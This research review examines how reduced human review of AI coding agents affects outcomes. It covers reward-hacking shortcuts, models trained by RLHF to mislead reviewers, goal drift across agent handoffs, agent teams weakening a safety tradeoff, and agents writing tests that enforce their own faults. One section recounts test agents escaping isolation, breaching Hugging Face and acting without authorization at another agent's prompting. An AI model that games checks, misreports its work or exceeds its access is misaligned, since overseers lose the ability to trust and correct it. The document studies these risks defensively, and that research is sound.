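Reviewers also need to know what a change is for. Rahman and colleagues, who surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, use the term "reviewability debt" for the missing explanations, evidence and ownership that a reviewer has to make up for. Even when a change is correct, a reviewer who isn't told why it was made can check that the code runs but may be unable to tell whether it does what someone wanted.

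Some AI developers say they have largely stopped reading code. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They propose comprehension audits, in which developers must explain their work to an auditor, because approval alone doesn't demonstrate understanding.

### Why a mostly reliable system is hard to watch

Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that more automation can make a system harder to oversee, partly because the people overseeing it lose skills they no longer use. Similarly, a developer who rarely debugs code has less practice to draw on when an agent's code is wrong.

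People also tend to accept an automated result instead of checking it themselves, which researchers call automation bias. Reliable output can encourage this. A careful reviewer finds a problem every few reviews when one change in five is faulty, but only about once in a hundred reviews when one in a hundred is, so a reviewer who skips one will usually see no harm. Reviewers get especially poor feedback when a change doesn't do what was intended, because a customer may discover the problem months later and the reviewer may never hear about it.

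Heavy workloads add to the problem. He and colleagues cite earlier research warning that people rely too much on automation when they cannot keep up with what they supervise. But in experiments that Kathleen Mosier and colleagues reported in 1996, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. An automated review could weaken that sense of accountability if the person approving a change assumes the AI has already checked it.

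Reviewers can be right to trust AI agents more and still let more faults through. Suppose a company merges 100 changes a month, 10 of them faulty, and its reviewers catch 60 percent of the faults, so four get through. Its agents then improve until only 5 percent of changes are faulty, but output triples and the reviewers, who now see fewer problems, catch only 30 percent. Between 10 and 11 of the 15 faulty changes a month now reach customers, more than twice as many as before, even though each change is less likely to be faulty.

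## What weaker review does to AI behavior and to the original request

Less review lets more mistakes through even if agents work as before. It could also change how they work. An agent gains more from a shortcut when nobody is likely to catch it, and training may then reinforce the shortcut. Models might learn to produce work that looks right to a hurried reviewer. When agents pass a request among themselves, its meaning can change without anyone noticing. The evidence is much stronger for some of these effects than for others.

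### When a shortcut pays

A small model shows why the chance of detection could matter. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. An agent can do a task honestly, which succeeds with probability h and earns 1 point, or 0 if it fails. Or it can take a shortcut, which earns 1 point if nobody notices and loses 1 point if a reviewer catches it. The reviewer does so with probability q, so the shortcut earns (1 − q) − q on average. It pays better than honest work when

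1 − 2q > h

Suppose h is 0.6 and reviewers catch 60 percent of the shortcuts in the work they read. If they read half of the work, q is 0.30 and the shortcut earns 0.4, less than the 0.6 from honest work. If they read a quarter, q is 0.15 and the shortcut earns 0.7. The agent's better choice switches when reviewers read less than a third of the work. Harder tasks need more review, because honest work is less likely to succeed:

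| Chance that honest work succeeds (h) | Share to read if reviewers catch 60% of shortcuts | Share to read if they catch 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8% | 17% |
| 0.6 | 33% | 67% |
| 0.3 | 58% | Reading everything is not enough |
| 0.1 | 75% | Reading everything is not enough |

A drop in review may therefore matter a great deal or not at all, depending on where it starts and what counts as review. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent. If each of those reviews had a 60 percent chance of catching a shortcut, q would fall from 0.53 to 0.41, still well above the 0.20 needed when h is 0.6. But the share of pull requests with a written review comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. If only those reviews could catch a shortcut, at the same 60 percent rate, q would fall from 0.23 to 0.13, and the shortcut would become worth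 taking.

A harsher penalty could make up for less review. If a reviewer who catches the shortcut takes away 3 points instead of 1, reading a sixth of the work is enough at h = 0.6. But a harsher penalty also gives the agent more to gain from hiding the shortcut.

The model assumes that an agent estimates its chance of detection and acts on it, and some evidence supports the general idea. Thaman's 13 models all exploited more on harder tasks, as a lower h would predict. The late o3 checkpoint that Højmark and colleagues tested broke its promise far less often when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) adds a little support by showing that code models learned in training to call correct programs buggy when the payoffs were lopsided enough. But these results concern task difficulty, the grader's preferences and the size of the reward, so they are only indirect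 evidence about how agents respond to the chance that a person will read their work.

### Unnoticed shortcuts in training

Training can reinforce an unnoticed shortcut without any such calculation by the model. In the earlier example of repeated training, a shortcut passed the tests 90 percent of the time and an honest attempt 50 percent. Suppose a reviewer now catches each passing shortcut with probability q, and the developer excludes the caught ones from the next round of training. Shortcuts then become more common only if 0.9 × (1 − q) is greater than 0.5, that is, if q is below about 0.44. If shortcuts start at 10 percent of attempts, after ten rounds they make up 98 percent with no review. They spread more slowly with q at 0.3, reaching 53 percent, and fall to 0.4 percent with q at 0.6.

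The best-supported effect is that successful cheating in training strengthens the tendency to cheat, which Rogero calls "almost tautologically true." The effect can be large. In the Qwen Team's experiment, far more attempts passed by gaming when no monitor penalized them.

A model trained with a flawed grader can also learn more than the shortcut the grader rewards. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes training reasoning models with graders that rewarded incorrect answers in a narrow field. The models became misaligned in many other areas, and the effect was stronger in models without safety training. These graders were designed to reward wrong answers. A grader that only misses some shortcuts also rewards plenty of honest work, so its effect could be much weaker.

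It is less clear how far this applies to people who review an agent's everyday work, because their approvals would train the model only if a developer used accepted changes as training examples. In that case, every shortcut a reviewer had missed would count as good work.

### Learning to look right

A model rewarded for human approval can earn more reward either by doing better work or by making its mistakes harder to see. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested which of these happens under reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

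The researchers trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They had people judge the models' work from before and after training, allowing 3 minutes per answer and 10 per program. For the stories, they tried one reward model based on judgments of similar arguments and another based on general chatbot ratings. For the programs, the reward depended only on passing the two easiest tests, because reviewers in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

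| Task | Rise in human approval | Wrong work accepted before training | Wrong work accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward from similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward from general ratings | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. After training, wrong programs often passed all of the reviewers' own tests. These programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic. The reviewers spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless.

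In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems with this experiment. The software had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the stories, so they could reward a persuasive argument but could not check whether it was true. About a third of the programming prompts were also cut off, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code.

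The critics reran the version with general ratings, using a newer model, the full stories and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent as the reward increased, reversing the original result. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended on other details of the setup as well as on the missing text. The critics reran only one of the three versions and did not repeat the study with human judges.

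The critique leaves little reason to trust the size of the effect that Wen and colleagues reported. Their flawed experiment may still fairly represent one situation, where the judge can't check the facts and the model has no way to be right. When the full story was available, correct answers became an effective way to earn the reward, and the model learned to give them. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and note that it has had this effect in systems optimized for user feedback. How often this happens in ordinary training remains uncertain.

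### How a request changes as it passes between agents

An agent also has to interpret its request, and it may settle an ambiguity without asking anyone. For example, a person might ask that a retry never charge a customer twice. A lead agent might summarize this as "ignore repeated requests that have the same key". A second agent builds this and decides to delete keys after 24 hours. A third agent writes a test that repeats a request with the same key. Each step is a reasonable reading of the one before it, but together they produce the key-checking program, which charges some customers twice. No agent checks any of these choices with the person who made the request.

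*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes how such handoffs can shorten the context, distort permissions and make it harder to work out who was responsible for what. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts hypothetical numbers on the loss. If each handoff loses a share ε of the intent, the share lost after k handoffs is

1 − (1 − ε)^k

If each handoff loses 3 percent, five handoffs lose about 14 percent and ten lose about 26 percent. The formula holds only if every handoff loses the same proportion and no later agent recovers any of the loss.

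Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how errors accumulate over many edits. They gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields, with pairs of instructions, the second of which should undo the first. For example, a model would split an accounting ledger into separate files by category and later merge them. Any difference from the original document counted as an error. After 20 edits without review, three leading models had damaged an average of about 25 percent of the content, and the average across all 19 models was 50 percent.

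The damage grew more slowly than the formula predicts. Claude Opus 4.6 preserved 94.2 percent of the content over the first two edits. At that rate it would have preserved 55 percent after 20 edits, but it preserved 73.1 percent. Seventeen of the 19 models kept Python code essentially intact, so accidental corruption may be a smaller problem in software than elsewhere. Each pair of instructions had a definite correct result, so the experiment did not test ambiguous requests.

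Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence of misinterpretation in *Lost in Delegation*. They asked four models for simple facts, such as the years in which several books came out. In one arrangement, a single agent searched the web itself. In another, a lead agent had to pass each question to a sub-agent and saw only its final answer. On older facts, both arrangements were right 77 percent of the time on average. On facts too recent for the models to have learned in training, the single agent was right 75 percent of the time and the lead agent with a sub-agent 66 percent.

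Lead agents often added details that the request had not given, such as whether a title belonged to a book or a film. When GPT-5 delegated requests about recent books, only 4 to 6 percent of these added details were correct. One request was about *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel, but GPT-5 asked its sub-agent when a song of that name came out. The sub-agent correctly answered 2015, which met the specification it was given but left the user with the wrong answer.

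Single agents made wrong guesses too, but they saw the search results themselves and had a chance to correct their mistakes. Delegation still beat the single agent in 10 of 32 combinations of model, topic and period. Telling sub-agents to report failed searches helped only a little.

Agents can also stray from a goal over a long task, which researchers call goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. They told each agent to pursue either profit or low emissions, then supplied news and emails that favored the other goal without changing the instructions. All four models drifted to some extent. They drifted more after spending longer on a temporary side goal, and less when the original instructions stated the goal forcefully.

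Newer models do much better at this. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found almost no drift in models from 2025 over 30 steps of the same kind of pressure. But the problem returned when these models took over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted. Several continued in the wrong direction, and some seemed to recognize the right goal but failed to return to it fully. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. So an early mistake can affect a stronger agent that inherits the work, unless someone corrects it before the handoff.

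The evidence that handoffs can alter a request is fairly strong, although the size of the effect varies by task and model. None of these four experiments placed a person between the steps, so they don't show how much of the loss a human check would prevent.

### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Dividing the work can also leave nobody responsible for the result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, a project manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose a compromise.

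With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and no more than 5 points for two less capable models. But on a second task, keeping misinformation out of news recommendations, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's results on one task therefore did not reliably predict how a team of its copies would behave on another.

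Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, notice that it missed patients, and try to fix it. Adjusting for these three behaviors reduced the single agent's average advantage from 24 points to 4.

The evidence for this explanation has limits. The language model that identified the behaviors had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its judgments, although it had to support each one with a quotation. On the news task, the behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. All the models came from Anthropic's Claude family.

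Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap between teams and single agents, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. Adding a group chat or telling every programmer to take responsibility for safety did not reliably close it either. The most reliable remedy was to name one agent safety lead, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. This brought teams back into the range of single agents on the sepsis task. On the news task, it worked for every model except Opus 4.6, which still had an 8-point gap.

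The request set two incompatible goals, so a team that favored cost did not simply disobey it. The person who made the request should still worry that dividing the work changed a life-and-death compromise by as much as 59 points without anyone deciding to change it. People who review one pull request at a time could also miss such a change, because each part may look fine on its own.

### Weeks of warning signs at OpenAI

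In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped their isolated test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a main cause was that the agents were looking for answers to their tests.

Similar behavior had appeared earlier. Complex forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and the training reinforced them. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program copied the original and received a high reward. An internal team noticed unauthorized activity in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff also investigated a security alert on June 27 and decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI did not connect its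 agents to the breach until July 20.

Honest work was unlikely to succeed on many of the tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. One agent recognized that it lacked authorization, but it went ahead without any person's approval after another agent posted a message telling it to go.

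OpenAI's automated monitors, which read models' written reasoning, were not running on these evaluations. The company estimates that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But more monitoring might not have been enough, since people had already seen some of the signs without understanding their importance. OpenAI says only that the reinforcement in training may have contributed, and a single incident can't show how much.

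OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes similar trouble with a model trained for long tasks. It reports that tests before internal use missed new kinds of failure, and that OpenAI paused access after seeing them. It adds that a model's persistence on long tasks gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

### Testing the effect of review itself

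Very little of this evidence comes from experiments that change how much of an agent's work people review. Most of the researchers instead varied the task, the reward, the instructions or the team structure.

A few experiments come closer. The Qwen Team trained models with and without a monitor, but the monitor was software and checked every attempt. Wen and colleagues also trained models on a more accurate measure of correctness, and these models misled people far less often when they were wrong. That comparison varied the quality of the checking rather than the amount, and it shares some of the flaws that the critics found.

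*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tested how models respond to an evaluator's apparent strictness by training them with labels that described the evaluator, then changing the labels. Under strict labels, these models wrongly agreed 21.6 percent of the time on average, compared with 47.9 percent for models trained without labels. The models trained with labels made more errors as the labels implied a more permissive evaluator. However, three of the nine training runs did not show this pattern, and describing an evaluator as lenient is different from lowering the chance of any review.

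Records of real projects can't easily fill the gap, because researchers disagree even about whether review is declining. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 to about 14 percent by early 2026. That is an increase in oversight, but Yu and colleagues found that individual reviewers were becoming less demanding. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, agents' changes received either more or less independent review than people's, depending on whether the developer who started the agent counted as a reviewer.

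A direct experiment would assign similar tasks at random to different levels of human review and judge all the results with the same withheld tests. It would also need to separate the effects of incentive from those of learning. One version could change only what a finished model is told about its chance of review, and another could change how many attempts people check during training.

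## What it shows when code passes tests written by its own author

When people read less of an agent's code, they rely more on its tests, which the agent often wrote too. Passing those tests doesn't prove the code is correct, because the agent wrote both the program and the tests from its own reading of the specification. If that reading is wrong, the program gives wrong results and the tests expect those same results, so every test passes.

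Sion and April write Ŝ for the agent's interpretation of the specification S. A pass shows that the program agrees with Ŝ on the tested inputs. It is evidence that the program meets S only to the extent that Ŝ matches S, and evidence that the program does what people intended only to the extent that S also captures that intent. Agreement between the code and its tests shows that they are consistent with each other, but correctness requires agreement with something outside them.

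Software testers call the difficulty of determining the right output for a given input the oracle problem. An agent that writes its own tests has to determine the right output twice, once for the code and once for the tests. A pass can't reveal errors that the code and the tests share, so its value depends on how common those errors are. Self-written tests can still be useful, and the agent may usually interpret the task correctly.

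### Three failures in the payment service

Suppose the payment service's written rule allows only one charge per key within 24 hours and ties each key to the customer, so the key still counts after a new login. A test suite can pass despite three different failures.

- **Shared misreading.** The agent takes the key to belong to the login session, and its program looks up keys by session. One of its tests repeats a request within a session and expects one charge. Another logs in again, sends the same key and expects two charges. Both pass. A developer who later corrects the program will see the second test fail.
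- **Tests bent to fit the code.** The agent reads the rule correctly but makes a slip, so the program stores the key under the session. The test that logs in again expects one charge and fails. The agent changes the expected number to two, or it never chose a number in advance and copied the program's output.
- **Omission.** The agent reads the rule correctly and the program is right, but no test logs in again. If another agent changes the program next month so that keys belong to sessions, the suite will still pass.

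Misreading the specification and changing a test to match the code's output can produce identical files, but the two problems need different remedies. A second reader can catch a misreading unless they make the same mistake. Tests written by someone who hasn't seen the code can't be fitted to its output. If the tests omit a case, the remedy is to add more, which the original author could do if made aware of the gap.

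### Why separate authors make the same mistakes

Having someone else write the tests seems an obvious safeguard. Engineers have long tried a similar idea, N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program from the same specification and the system takes the majority answer. It works well only if the versions rarely fail on the same inputs.

In 1985, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published a model of why versions that people write separately can still fail together. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. The chance that one version fails on a random input is the average of θ, written E[θ]. Two separately written versions both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so over all inputs

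P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the joint failure rate we would expect if failures were independent. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, joint failures are more common than that rate, even if the teams never communicate.

Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard, and each of two versions fails on half of the hard inputs and no others, or 0.5 percent of all inputs. If their failures were independent across all inputs, both would fail on 0.0025 percent of them (0.005²). If their failures are independent only among the hard inputs, both fail on 0.25 percent of all inputs (0.01 × 0.5²), a hundred times as many. If a single reading determines both answers, the versions always fail together, on 0.5 percent of inputs.

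This is a common-mode failure, in which two supposedly separate checks fail on the same cases because they share a cause. A test's expected output is like the answer from a second version of the program. Two authors who both get an input wrong may still give different answers, in which case the test fails and someone investigates. The rate at which both are wrong is therefore an upper limit on how often a shared difficulty hides a fault.

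Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from the same specification, and the engineer Jack Ganssle reports that each version ran on a million automated tests. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson found in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (1990) that the individual versions were extremely reliable, but that more than one failed on the same input substantially more often than they would have if failures were independent. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had used. Some proponents of N-version programming still criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

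Programs written by language models also tend to fail on the same inputs. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had 12 models write solutions to 224 contest problems in five programming languages. They kept the solutions that passed three basic tests. On ordinary inputs, about 66 percent of pairs of solutions failed together significantly more often than chance would predict. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, 72 percent did.

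A majority vote among five solutions raised reliability only from 88 to 91 percent. That was 44 percent of the gain expected if the solutions had failed independently, and the share fell to 24 percent when all five came from the same model. Changing the style of the prompt made almost no difference. The baseline treats all tests within a group as equally hard, so some of the shared failures above it reflect the effect that Eckhardt and Lee described and are not a sign that models copy one another's reasoning. Whatever the cause, shared failures make a second opinion less useful than an independent one would be.

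### How much a pass is worth

Passing the tests still makes a program more likely to be correct, because tests can catch the faults they don't share with the code. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in light of evidence, shows how much more likely. In this example, the numbers are invented and "correct" means agreeing with the specification. Suppose 80 percent of an agent's programs are correct. Of the faults in the rest, 60 percent are misreadings and 40 percent are slips. The tests catch 90 percent of the faults they don't share and never reject a correct program.

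Out of 100 programs, 80 are correct, 12 contain a misreading and 8 contain a slip. The author's own tests share every misreading, so all 12 of those programs pass, along with an average of 0.8 of the 8 slips. The chance that a program is correct, given that it passed, is

80 / (80 + 12 + 0.8) ≈ 86 percent

Now suppose a separate tester shares only one misreading in ten. That lets through 1.2 of the 12 misread programs. The tests also miss a tenth of the other 10.8 and a tenth of the slips:

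80 / (80 + 1.2 + 1.08 + 0.8) ≈ 96 percent

| Share of misreadings the tests repeat | Faulty programs that pass, out of 100 programs | Chance that a program that passed is correct |
|---|---|---|
| All (the author's own tests) | 12.8 | 86% |
| Half | 7.4 | 92% |
| One in ten | 3.1 | 96% |
| None | 2.0 | 98% |

More testing by the same author hardly helps. Even if the author's tests caught every slip, the share of passing programs that are correct would rise only to 87 percent (80/92). Of the 12.8 faulty programs that pass, 12 come from misreading the request. A person with little time for review would do better to check how the agent understood the request than to look for slips. If the agent edits its tests until they pass, all 100 programs pass and the share stays at 80 percent.

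In *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025) had each of 16 models write ten programs per task and compared the programs' outputs on 1,000 generated inputs. If a task has one right answer and two programs disagree, at least one of them is wrong. The chance that two programs disagree is therefore at most twice the chance that a single program is wrong. Agreement doesn't show that the programs are correct, since all ten may share an error.

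In about a third of the tasks where some programs were wrong, the programs all agreed. On MBPP, a collection of basic Python problems, the average error rate was 30 percent over all tasks and 19 percent where the programs agreed. On HumanEval, another collection of short problems, the rates were 11 and 5 percent. Agreement was evidence of correctness on both benchmarks, but checking for it missed a substantial share of the errors.

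*Coding Triangle* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared how often models' solutions to programming contest problems from AtCoder passed the official tests and tests the models had written. When a model wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs, its pass rate was up to 40 points higher than on the official tests. When it wrote only the inputs and a correct solution supplied the outputs, its pass rate was at most 5 points higher. The two sets of inputs were not identical, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that most of the inflation came from wrong expected outputs rather than easy inputs.

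The pass rate on self-written tests stayed below 100 percent, so these tests caught some errors. The models' wrong solutions tended to fail the same official tests, while people's wrong solutions failed in more varied ways. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a similar finding, in which models wrote tests that concentrated on the mistakes models make and neglected the more varied mistakes of human programmers. The 40-point figure is probably out of date, because the models in *Coding Triangle* date from 2024 and early 2025 and newer ones solve far more contest problems.

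### Tests that follow the code

An agent that writes its tests after the code can see the code while writing them. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how this affects the tests' ability to detect faults. They collected faulty programs that five models had written for three sets of programming tasks, choosing faults that were fairly hard to expose. Each model then wrote tests either in the conversation that contained the faulty program or in a fresh one with only the task description. A test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

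Tests written in the continued conversation detected about 14 percent of the faults, and tests written in a fresh one detected 25 percent. All five models did better with the fresh start. Showing a model the code in a fresh conversation lowered detection about as much as continuing the old conversation did. With the code present, adding the task description improved detection by only about 2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Instructions to reason step by step or to verify the tests led the models to write more tests but didn't remove the disadvantage.

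Other measurements suggest that the cause is the tests' expected outputs. Tests written from the description alone often triggered the faulty behavior less than tests written with the code in view, yet they detected it more. The tests written with the code in view reached the fault but were more likely to expect the wrong output. Tests written in fresh conversations still missed three quarters of the faults. Hiding the code prevents a model from copying the code's behavior, but the model can still misread the task again or leave out the important case.

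Ma and Eisty (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, add a little evidence from ten real bugs. Five models wrote test oracles from a plain description of the required behavior, without seeing code. For four of the models, the oracles agreed with the requirement more often than with the existing program, by about 2 to 3 points.

Some tools generate regression tests, which are meant to warn developers when a later change breaks something, and keep only those that pass on the current version of the code they check. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, examined what happens when that version is faulty. They introduced faults by making small changes to the code from 145 merged pull requests in SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three large Python projects. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed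 and that at least one model-written test could detect.

Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote a test for each faulty version. It saw the code from before the pull request and the faulty code after it, but never the correct version. It could revise its test up to six times to make it pass on the faulty code. The researchers ran the results on both the faulty and the correct versions:

| Result of the generated test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
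|---|---|---|---|
| Passes only on the faulty code (enforces the fault) | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Passes only on the correct code (reveals the fault) | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

In one SciPy example, a fault reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so an ordinary call raised an error. The generated test required that error, so it passed on the faulty code and would fail once someone fixed the code.

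The study's design largely determines which kind of test is more common. A test that reveals the fault must fail on the faulty code, and the procedure tells the model to avoid such failures. The revealing tests in the table are the ones that still failed when the attempts ran out, and existing tools would have discarded them. The figures therefore show the risk of using code as its own specification, but not how often an agent with a clear request would write tests that enforce a fault. The faults were also artificial.

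Charoosaei and colleagues found that between 83 and 91 percent of the enforcing tests still enforced their fault at the end of the project history they followed. This is expected, since a test's verdict changes only if someone changes the test or the code it exercises. The projects' own later tests exposed the fault in only 36 percent of cases in SciPy, 6 percent in Qiskit and 8 percent in pandas, so a developer can't count on ordinary maintenance to find such errors.

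Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Meets Verification*, call using a program as its own oracle a "circularity of error". But agents also have legitimate reasons to change a failing test, because model-written tests are often wrong. In the same paper, only 35 to 51 percent of the tests that a small Gemma model wrote for one benchmark were valid. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026), two small Qwen models wrote tests for 114 contest problems. The tests' expected outputs matched those of three accepted programs only 28 percent of the time for one model and 50 percent for the other.

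When half of the expected outputs are wrong, a failing test is weak evidence against the code, and the right fix is often to correct the test. In the record, that correction looks the same as an agent changing a test just to make the code pass. Telling the two apart requires a source outside the program, such as the specification or the person who made the request.

### Tests that check very little

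Some tests run the code without usefully checking the result, so they pass unless it crashes. Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, looked for explicit checks in 86,156 sets of changes to test files, taken from 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents. They counted a check as strong if it compared a value, tested for a particular error or type, or looked for particular content. A check counted as weak if it tested only that a result existed.

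By this measure, 80.2 percent of the changes contained weak checks or none. The figure exaggerates the problem, because many of the changes edited existing files that may already have contained strong checks. Among new test files, which allow a fairer comparison, the share with strong checks ranged from 18 percent for OpenAI Codex to 67 percent for Claude Code.

Banik and colleagues classified checks by their form, so a check classified as strong could still compare the result with the wrong value. The agents were active between December 2024 and July 2025, and Codex produced 65 percent of the pull requests, so the study's percentages may not describe current agents. They still show that the presence of test files in a pull request is a poor indicator of how much the tests check.

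### An experiment in which the code was correct

Sion and April compared an agent's own tests with tests from a separate verifier, using three small services. They wrote the service for documents and payments themselves, and two other AI models wrote the other two, for booking rooms and lending equipment. Each service had ten written requirements and a set of withheld tests. The three services had 46 seeded faults in total, each a small edit to a correct program that left it passing the visible tests but failing the withheld ones.

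The builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, received the specification and visible tests, wrote a program and its own tests, and had up to five rounds to make all the tests pass. A verifier then wrote more tests in a fresh context, without the builder's conversation. In some conditions, the verifier saw only the specification and the name of what it had to test. In others, it also saw the builder's program. In the fullest condition, it worked from the specification before seeing the program. The researchers ran each service five times and registered their two main hypotheses in advance.

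They had expected passing tests to overstate the quality of the builder's code. Instead, its final program passed every withheld test in all 15 runs. With no natural faults to find, the researchers could only measure how many seeded faults each set of tests would have caught:

| Who wrote the tests | Documents and payments | Room booking | Equipment loans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% |
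| Fresh context, specification only | 84.3% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 90.6% |
| Fresh context, specification and program | 91.4% | 96.5% | 93.3% | 93.7% |
| Fresh context, specification first and program later | 92.9% | 100.0% | 93.3% | 95.4% |
| The same two steps with another provider's model | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% |

The first registered hypothesis was that a fresh context with both steps would detect more faults than the builder's own tests. The fresh context did better on 11 faults and worse on one, with 34 ties (p = 0.006 after correction for two hypotheses). There was no difference on the equipment service, where both sets of tests caught the same 14 of 15 faults every time.

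Of the three failures, only omission appeared. In every run on the first service, for example, the builder correctly tied payment keys to the customer but didn't test that they still worked after a new login, so its tests never caught the seeded fault that tied keys to a session. They also never caught a similar fault in how the service split long lists into pages. The fresh verifier caught these two faults in 6 of 10 opportunities.

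It is less clear that independence caused the improvement. The two-step verifier condition used about 126,000 tokens (pieces of text that a model reads or writes) per run on top of the builder's work. The verifier also received altered versions of the program that its tests had failed to catch, so it could add tests for them. No condition gave the builder, with its own context intact, the same budget and hints. Extra effort might have closed part of the gap, especially since the problem was omission rather than misunderstanding.

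Seeing the program appeared to help the verifier here but hurt in the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, probably because the program was correct here and faulty there. A tester can learn from correct code which cases need attention and what should happen in them, but faulty code can lead the tester to mistake the fault for intended behavior. *Coding Triangle* also found that models wrote better tests after seeing correct human solutions. However, a tester doesn't yet know whether the program is correct.

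The second registered hypothesis was that replacing the verifier with another provider's model would change the result, with no prediction about the direction. GPT-5.5 did worse than the Claude verifier on 13 faults and better on none. The study compared only one pair of models, so it can't separate the effect of a different provider from a difference in skill. The GPT-5.5 condition also used only about 70,000 tokens per run, so less testing may explain some of the result.

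This is consistent with the finding by Nogueira and colleagues that different models share fewer failures. A tester from another provider helps most when the builder has misread the specification, since a different model may read it differently. The builder in this experiment didn't misread the specification, so there was no misreading for the other model to avoid.

Independent tests also introduced errors. A bug in the researchers' test software made every test that needed arguments fail, whatever the program did. In one run, the builder noticed the bug and correctly left its program unchanged. The bug accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests first counted as wrong. Only 0.7 to 2.3 percent of the verifiers' tests actually expected the wrong result. Both main conclusions held after the tests were rescored.

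Even this low rate matters if a single failing test blocks a release. In a suite of 100 tests, a 0.7 percent error rate gives about even odds that at least one is wrong. After rescoring, the tests from the two-step Claude verifier would still have blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs.

Verifiers that started from the specification alone also raised at least one open question in 91 percent of runs, a benefit the detection rates don't measure. Sion and April had deliberately left some points open, such as whether an empty payment key is valid. The Claude verifier often asked about the empty key when it read the specification first, but the builder never did. No agent asked whether an administrator may read every customer's documents. Sion and April propose that a person settle such questions in a written contract before any code exists, but the experiment did not test this step.

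## When a self-written check can establish correctness

Some checks are reliable no matter who writes them. Suppose an agent says that 391 is not prime because it equals 17 × 23, and supplies a short program that multiplies the two numbers. If the program outputs 391, it proves the claim even though the agent wrote both the answer and the check, because the rules of multiplication don't depend on the agent.

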